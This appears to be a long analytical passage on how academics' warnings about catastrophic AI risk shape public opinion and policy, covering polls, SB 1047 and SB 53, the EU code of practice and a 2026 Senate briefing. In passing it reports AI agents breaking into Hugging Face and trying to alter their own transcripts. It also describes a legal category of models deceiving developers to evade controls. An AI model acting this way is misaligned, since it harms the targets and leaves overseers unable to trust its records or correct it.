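Kestin and Soares studied how a Harvard audience responded to a warning about AI. The audience heard a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and a short round of questions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

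The effect was greatest among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. All the groups started from similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as the others did. Field likewise found no clear change when AI experts read short texts about the risk.

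The Harvard study is much weaker evidence than the Zurich experiments. It had no control group, the speaker was a co-author, and listeners may have felt pressure to agree with him. They had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Even if the change was real, it may not have lasted, since most of the effects in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments faded within months.

None of these studies measured whether people trust a scientist less after hearing a warning. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using national surveys that asked Americans to rate different kinds of scientists from 1 to 5.

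| Statement about the scientists | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans regard AI scientists as fairly competent but doubt that they can prevent unintended consequences. The survey question covered everyone in the field, and many respondents may have been thinking of those who build the systems, so the result doesn't show distrust of people who warn about AI. Someone who shares Hinton's fears would have good reason to rate AI scientists poorly on preventing unintended consequences.

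### Public opinion and its causes

In an AP-NORC poll in the autumn of 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it.

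Researchers' views on the pace of development are close to the public's, since more than half of those in the survey that Sandle reported favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The two groups differ more in their general outlook. CBS News describes the public as more pessimistic than optimistic about AI, while few of the researchers in the London survey thought in 2024 that its risks outweigh its benefits. Events in the two years between the surveys may partly explain this gap.

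On some questions, the public is less alarmed than experts are. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, considered a serious AI disaster by 2050 much less likely than the experts did. People can dislike the speed of AI development without expecting a disaster, because they may be worried about jobs, children or electricity bills. Ron Theusch, a truck driver the Associated Press interviewed for its report on the poll, said his main concern was his own job.

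The AP-NORC poll can't show that academics caused any of this concern. It recorded what people thought at one time, without comparing those who had heard academics' warnings with those who had not. There were also many other possible causes in 2026:

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which seems to have caused alarm well beyond the AI companies, according to Fortune (2026).
- OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that publicly warned of cyberattacks in August, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports.
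- Company leaders called for slower development.
- Data centres became an issue in the midterm election campaigns.

Fiction may have contributed too, since Theusch brought up *The Terminator* when he talked about losing control of AI.

Some of the concern is older than these events. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the May 2023 statement. This doesn't isolate the influence of academics either, because the heads of the leading AI companies had also signed the statement. Agreement also varies by audience. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates endorsed the statement.

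Researchers could measure the influence of academics by showing the same warning to randomly chosen groups, attributing it to a professor for one group and to a company head for another. They would then have to question the participants again months later.

### Whether scientists should campaign

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. They dismissed warnings of existential risk as "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that these warnings help technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price called this little short of reckless. Price co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has a stake in the subject.

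His main argument is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who thinks scientists must consider the consequences of being wrong, as everyone else must. Emergency rooms treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks rather than miss a real one, and criminal courts let some guilty people go rather than convict an innocent person. On this view, a scientist needs much stronger evidence to dismiss the risk of extinction than to warn of it.

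Price uses the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate the danger of dismissing experts. The night before the shuttle's launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, managers overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died.

Price's principle would prohibit almost anything if applied literally. NASA's engineers put the risk of catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100 launches, which for a crew of seven means an average of 0.07 deaths per launch. With eight billion lives at stake, a risk of about 1 in 114 billion would produce the same average. Nobody could prove that any powerful technology is that safe. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone can demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster, however improbable the threat.

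Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The survey figures are unreliable, but even if the 5% median were ten times too high, the risk would still be 1 in 200.

Price makes a good case against ridiculing the concern, but his argument is less useful to an academic deciding what to campaign for. A pause in AI development could delay useful medicines, and a false alarm could make people ignore the next warning. Douglas's principle requires scientists to consider these consequences too.

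Campaigning may also make a scientist less credible. In one online experiment with invented academic profiles, people found politically neutral scientists the most credible, and found the others less credible the more strongly they leaned left or right. So far, this may be less of a problem for warnings about AI. On Walter's five-point scale, liberals and conservatives were 0.28 points apart in their overall view of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. The gap could widen now that President Trump openly opposes a slowdown.

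The roles of adviser and campaigner are hardest to separate when the same person holds both. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no specific policy recommendations, but he has signed statements that make specific demands. He and Maria Ressa both signed the September 2025 call for red lines, and since 2026 they have co-chaired the United Nations panel on AI. A government that dislikes the panel's findings could cite their signatures to portray it as partisan. But excluding everyone who has taken a public position would rule out many of the people who know the subject best, including LeCun.

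Academics who say nothing until the evidence is conclusive still affect the debate. Governments and companies keep making decisions, and journalists will quote somebody else, often a person with a product to sell. Price notes that doing nothing is one of the options when a choice can't be avoided, and silence is a choice in the same sense. Silence can be sensible for a researcher with no relevant expertise. Others can state which event they fear, over what period and on what evidence, and present any demand for a pause or a new law as a separate judgement.

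## How academic work enters policy

Academics who study catastrophic AI risk reach governments by five main routes:

- They testify at hearings or brief legislators in private.
- They write reports that a government commissions.
- They draft rules for officials to adopt.
- They sit on standing panels of experts.
- They take temporary posts in government bodies.

Academics have much more control over government policy when they draft rules than when they give testimony. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, but the senators were free to ignore them. When an academic drafts a rule, their wording can become a legal requirement.

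Politicians often look for an expert who supports what they already want, so being cited does not prove that an academic influenced policy. It is fairer to also consider what would probably have happened without the academics and who else was pushing for the same result.

### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers of these models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and answer to a new state board. Developers would also have needed the ability to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

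Academics argued on both sides. Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote a joint letter supporting the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in an opinion piece that the bill would harm American innovation. She also had a business interest through her AI start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024).

The industry was also divided, with Google, Meta and OpenAI opposing the bill and Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supporting it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored it.

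Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied whether or not a model was used for anything risky. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

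Li's side won, but there is little sign that her arguments led to the veto. Newsom's veto message names no academic and cites no study. It does mention that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Three of the best known of these companies wanted the veto. Newsom would probably have had enough reason to reject the bill even if no professor had opposed it.

### The governor's experts

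Alongside the veto, Newsom announced that a group of researchers led by Li would help design new rules. Her co-leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published its findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written mainly by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). Of the 23 contributors, 14 were at Stanford and five at Berkeley.

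The governor had asked an opponent of SB 1047 to lead the work, but expert review and public comment made a one-sided report less likely. Bengio and Lessig, who had both supported the bill, reviewed the draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology. The team then published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

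Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They argued that government should trust developers' expertise but verify their claims, citing cases in which companies had withheld inconvenient research. Oil companies, for example, did not fully share their internal evidence on climate change with policymakers. Some commenters thought this comparison unfair to AI companies, which already publish safety policies and test results.

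Bommasani and colleagues took the danger more seriously in the final version than in the draft. They wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even since March, and added several paragraphs on it. Much of this evidence came from documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is one reason they wanted outside verification.

### From recommendations to law

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. In July he amended it to include the experts' findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

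The table compares the main recommendations with the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). "Large developers" have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Recommendation | What the law requires | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety practices and tests | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model | Common standards for how much risk is too much |
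| Independent evaluators should be able to test models without fear of lawsuits or bans | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators and how far these were involved | Legal protection for independent testers |
| Whistleblower protection could extend to contractors and to dangers that break no law | Developers may not punish safety staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public | Contractors, and employees with no responsibility for safety |
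| Developers should have to report harmful events, and users should be able to | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and anyone may report one | Most near misses |
| Rules should not rely on training computation alone, and officials should revise thresholds | A state department must review the definitions every year | A threshold based on a model's tested abilities or its effects |

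The legislature clearly used the report. The law's opening findings mention it twice and copy one of its eight principles word for word. The instructions for the yearly review also follow the experts' advice closely. Officials must consider the same three things that Bommasani and colleagues had listed: how early a developer can know that the law applies to it, how hard this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check.

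The experts named whistleblower protection, third-party evaluations and public information as the key ways to increase transparency. The law repeats their sentence but omits third-party evaluations. The omission is consistent with the rest of the law, which doesn't require developers to give independent researchers access.

Bommasani and colleagues had also recommended more openness about where training data come from and how people use the models. SB 53 covers neither, though California passed a separate law on training data in 2024.

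The law departs furthest from the experts' advice in how it sets thresholds. The experts warned that training computation is a poor measure of risk because it doesn't reflect how people use a model, and that developers increasingly improve results by using more computation after training. The law nevertheless defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The experts also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, but the law uses revenue to determine which companies have heavier duties. Companies can at least check both numbers easily, whereas researchers still disagree about which tests of dangerous abilities to trust.

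SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the million deaths in the Delphi study. But because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes the gradual loss of human influence that Jan Kulveit and others describe.

The reporting duty is narrow too. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and two of those require death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own transcripts during the attack on Hugging Face, so that attack might qualify, but a company could argue that it didn't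 because the law does not specify how much higher the risk must be.

The law limits penalties to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. It also lacks the shutdown requirement and the state board that SB 1047 would have created.

### How much the experts mattered in California

SB 53 would probably have existed without the report. Wiener had introduced it five months before the report appeared and had campaigned for stricter rules the year before. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis, and one of them, Economic Security California Action, had co-sponsored SB 1047.

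The report probably did more to get the bill signed. Newsom had demanded rules informed by evidence, and his own experts had now supplied principles the bill could adopt, so a second veto would have been harder to explain. In his signing statement he called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

A weaker bill was easier to sign in any case. The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly makes existing practice compulsory and more uniform. The experts may have persuaded the governor or given both sides a respectable way to settle for less. The text doesn't show which, but it does show that academics influenced the details, since the criteria for the yearly review are too specific to have matched by chance.

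### Writing Europe's code of practice

In the European Union, academics wrote much of the detailed guidance themselves. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but does not specify how. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice that would provide this detail.

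Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing it. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts.

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The final code of July 2025 lists four that every covered developer must assess. Automated AI research and discrimination are no longer separate items, though developers must still consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights.

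Discrimination and automated AI research were both removed from the list. Critics who think extinction distracts from present harms could cite the first removal, but their argument doesn't explain the second, since automated AI research is central to fears of an intelligence explosion. Outsiders can't tell how much each change was due to the chairs' judgement and how much to pressure from companies or governments.

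Politicians as well as academics put loss of control on Europe's agenda. The preamble to the AI Act, which politicians had already agreed, mentions problems of human control, weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. The Act also called for a code and allowed the Commission to write common rules if nobody finished one in time. Europe would therefore probably still have had rules on these subjects without academic chairs, but the chairs influenced what developers have to do about them.

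Developers can comply with the Act without signing the code, which limits the drafters' influence further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused.

The drafting groups in California and Europe overlapped. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair for the European code's work on transparency, and his co-author Anka Reuel was a vice-chair for its work on governance. Bengio reviewed the California draft. This overlap helps explain why both texts rely on published safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports. It also makes their agreement less convincing, as with the two international reviews of the evidence.

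By default, the Act's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act also set up a standing scientific panel, which can send the Commission a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it thinks a smaller model may pose a systemic risk. This addresses one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that it could miss small but dangerous models.

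The panel's alerts became more useful in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can now demand information, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. An alert does not oblige it to do any of this. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, which could give the panel's academic members access to information that most of their colleagues lack.

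### Academics inside government

The UK AI Security Institute hires academics to work in government. In 2023, Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, became research director of the taskforce that later turned into the institute. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, has also been one of the institute's research directors.

A post of this kind gives the government specialists it could not easily train, and gives the specialists access to models and computing power that few universities can match. But a researcher who hopes to return to the institute has a reason to soften any criticism of the government.

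The institute also pays academics who stay at their universities. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million, funds outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. Such grants influence policy slowly, by increasing the number of people who can later advise a government. They also let a government department decide which questions those people study, much as philanthropic donors have done.

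Decision-makers refer to work by government institutes. In his veto message, Newsom praised the American institute's guidance on national security as an example of an evidence-based approach, and Bommasani and colleagues suggested that tests by the American and British institutes could help show which risk evaluations to trust. But the British institute has no legal power to stop a release. It influences companies mainly by finding faults that they choose to fix.

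### Hinton's briefing to Congress

On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing on the dangers of AI for members of the US Congress. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers: Hinton, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Asked how long legislators had to act, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down". He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl".

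Some of the politicians sounded convinced. Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, said people should control AI, not the reverse. According to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, Sanders thought members of Congress felt a growing urgency. But Sanders had invited the speakers because he was already worried, so his reaction is weak evidence of their effect.

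The order of events gives little reason to think the briefing had much influence. Six days before it, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. The next day, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, attributed the alarm in Congress to warnings by Anthropic insiders. Reuters (2026) reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* that on 15 September senators were discussing a duty of care, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

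Progress slowed after the briefing, and the bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The briefing probably didn't cause this, because on the morning it took place Everett and Gold had already described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut" (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

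Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set binding standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

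Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He wanted a role for independent judges, and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of differing state laws. He shared the concern about safety and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk.

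Warner and Cruz both accepted that there was a risk but disagreed about who should have power over the companies, so more scientific evidence would not have resolved the dispute. In the remarks Roll Call quotes, the bill's supporters cited incidents the companies had disclosed and the pressure of upcoming stock market listings, not Hinton.

The companies had better access to political leaders. That same day, their chief executives had lunch with President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson and signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside review. Johnson did not commit to any legislation.

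The elections changed the prospects more than the briefing had. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, planned an AI agenda for January, and Cruz hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk.

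Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special panel on AI because it would have taken work away from their own committees. In early December, the AP predicted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that progress would be difficult, partly because Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry. If Hinton's estimate is right, the new Congress will have a little over eight months from its first sitting in January to pass a law.

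Hinton's briefing may still have helped individual members understand the issue or defend a vote later. A private meeting leaves little public evidence of such help, whereas anyone can compare the California report's advice with the law line by line.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Newsom and the supporters of SB 1047 agreed that a government should not wait for a catastrophe before it acts, but they disagreed about how much it must know first.

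Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments can base early action on theory, simulations and the history of similar problems, as well as on observed harm. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause enormous damage. They also pointed out that early design choices are hard to reverse. The internet's foundations, for example, still reflect decisions made before security was a major concern.

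The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, estimated that doing nothing would eventually cost at least 5% of world output a year, whereas cutting emissions would cost about 1%. It is a good example of a government getting useful advice despite uncertainty, but it drew on far more data than anyone has for an AI catastrophe.

Seat belts are a less helpful example. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968. People were already dying in car crashes, so officials could count the deaths and test whether belts prevented them. The example shows that a safety rule need not ruin an industry, but not how to regulate a danger that has not yet appeared.

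The case for waiting is strongest when lawmakers might regulate the wrong thing. SB 1047 used the cost of training a model as a threshold. Within months of the veto, developers were getting better results by giving models more computing time to answer, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a strong model could be trained more cheaply. A threshold written into law in 2024 would soon have needed revision. The argument about early choices also applies to laws, since a badly designed law can be hard to remove.

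A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to settle. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance, *p*, of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if

0.5 × *p* × $1,000 billion > $1 billion, which means *p* > 0.2%.

The rule is well worth its cost if the yearly risk is 1%, but not if it is 0.05%. Expert estimates are not precise enough to settle such a question. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates for a much larger catastrophe by 2030 differ more than tenfold depending on how fast AI progresses.

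The calculation also leaves out what a government could learn by waiting. If a year of research would show whether the rule works, a short delay may be sensible, as long as a disaster is unlikely in the meantime. If progress is fast or the harm would be permanent, the same delay could be very dangerous. People who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years therefore have a reason to act early, even if they share the other side's doubts about a particular rule.

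Bommasani and colleagues proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for disclosure and incident reporting. Such rules cost relatively little, are useful even if the danger turns out to be small, and can show whether stricter rules are necessary. This is the most persuasive part of their case, and it may explain why SB 53 became law when SB 1047 didn't.

Disclosure rules also have limits. Some critics call a focus on disclosure "transparency washing", because a company can publish a risk and keep taking it. Reporting can also fail. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that doctors and others often don't report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. An AI company has more to lose from reporting an incident than a doctor does.

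Academics will see little of the evidence generated under California's SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the summaries that large developers must submit about the risks of models they use internally, but both are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but only with anonymised totals, so researchers will still have to ask developers which models failed and why.
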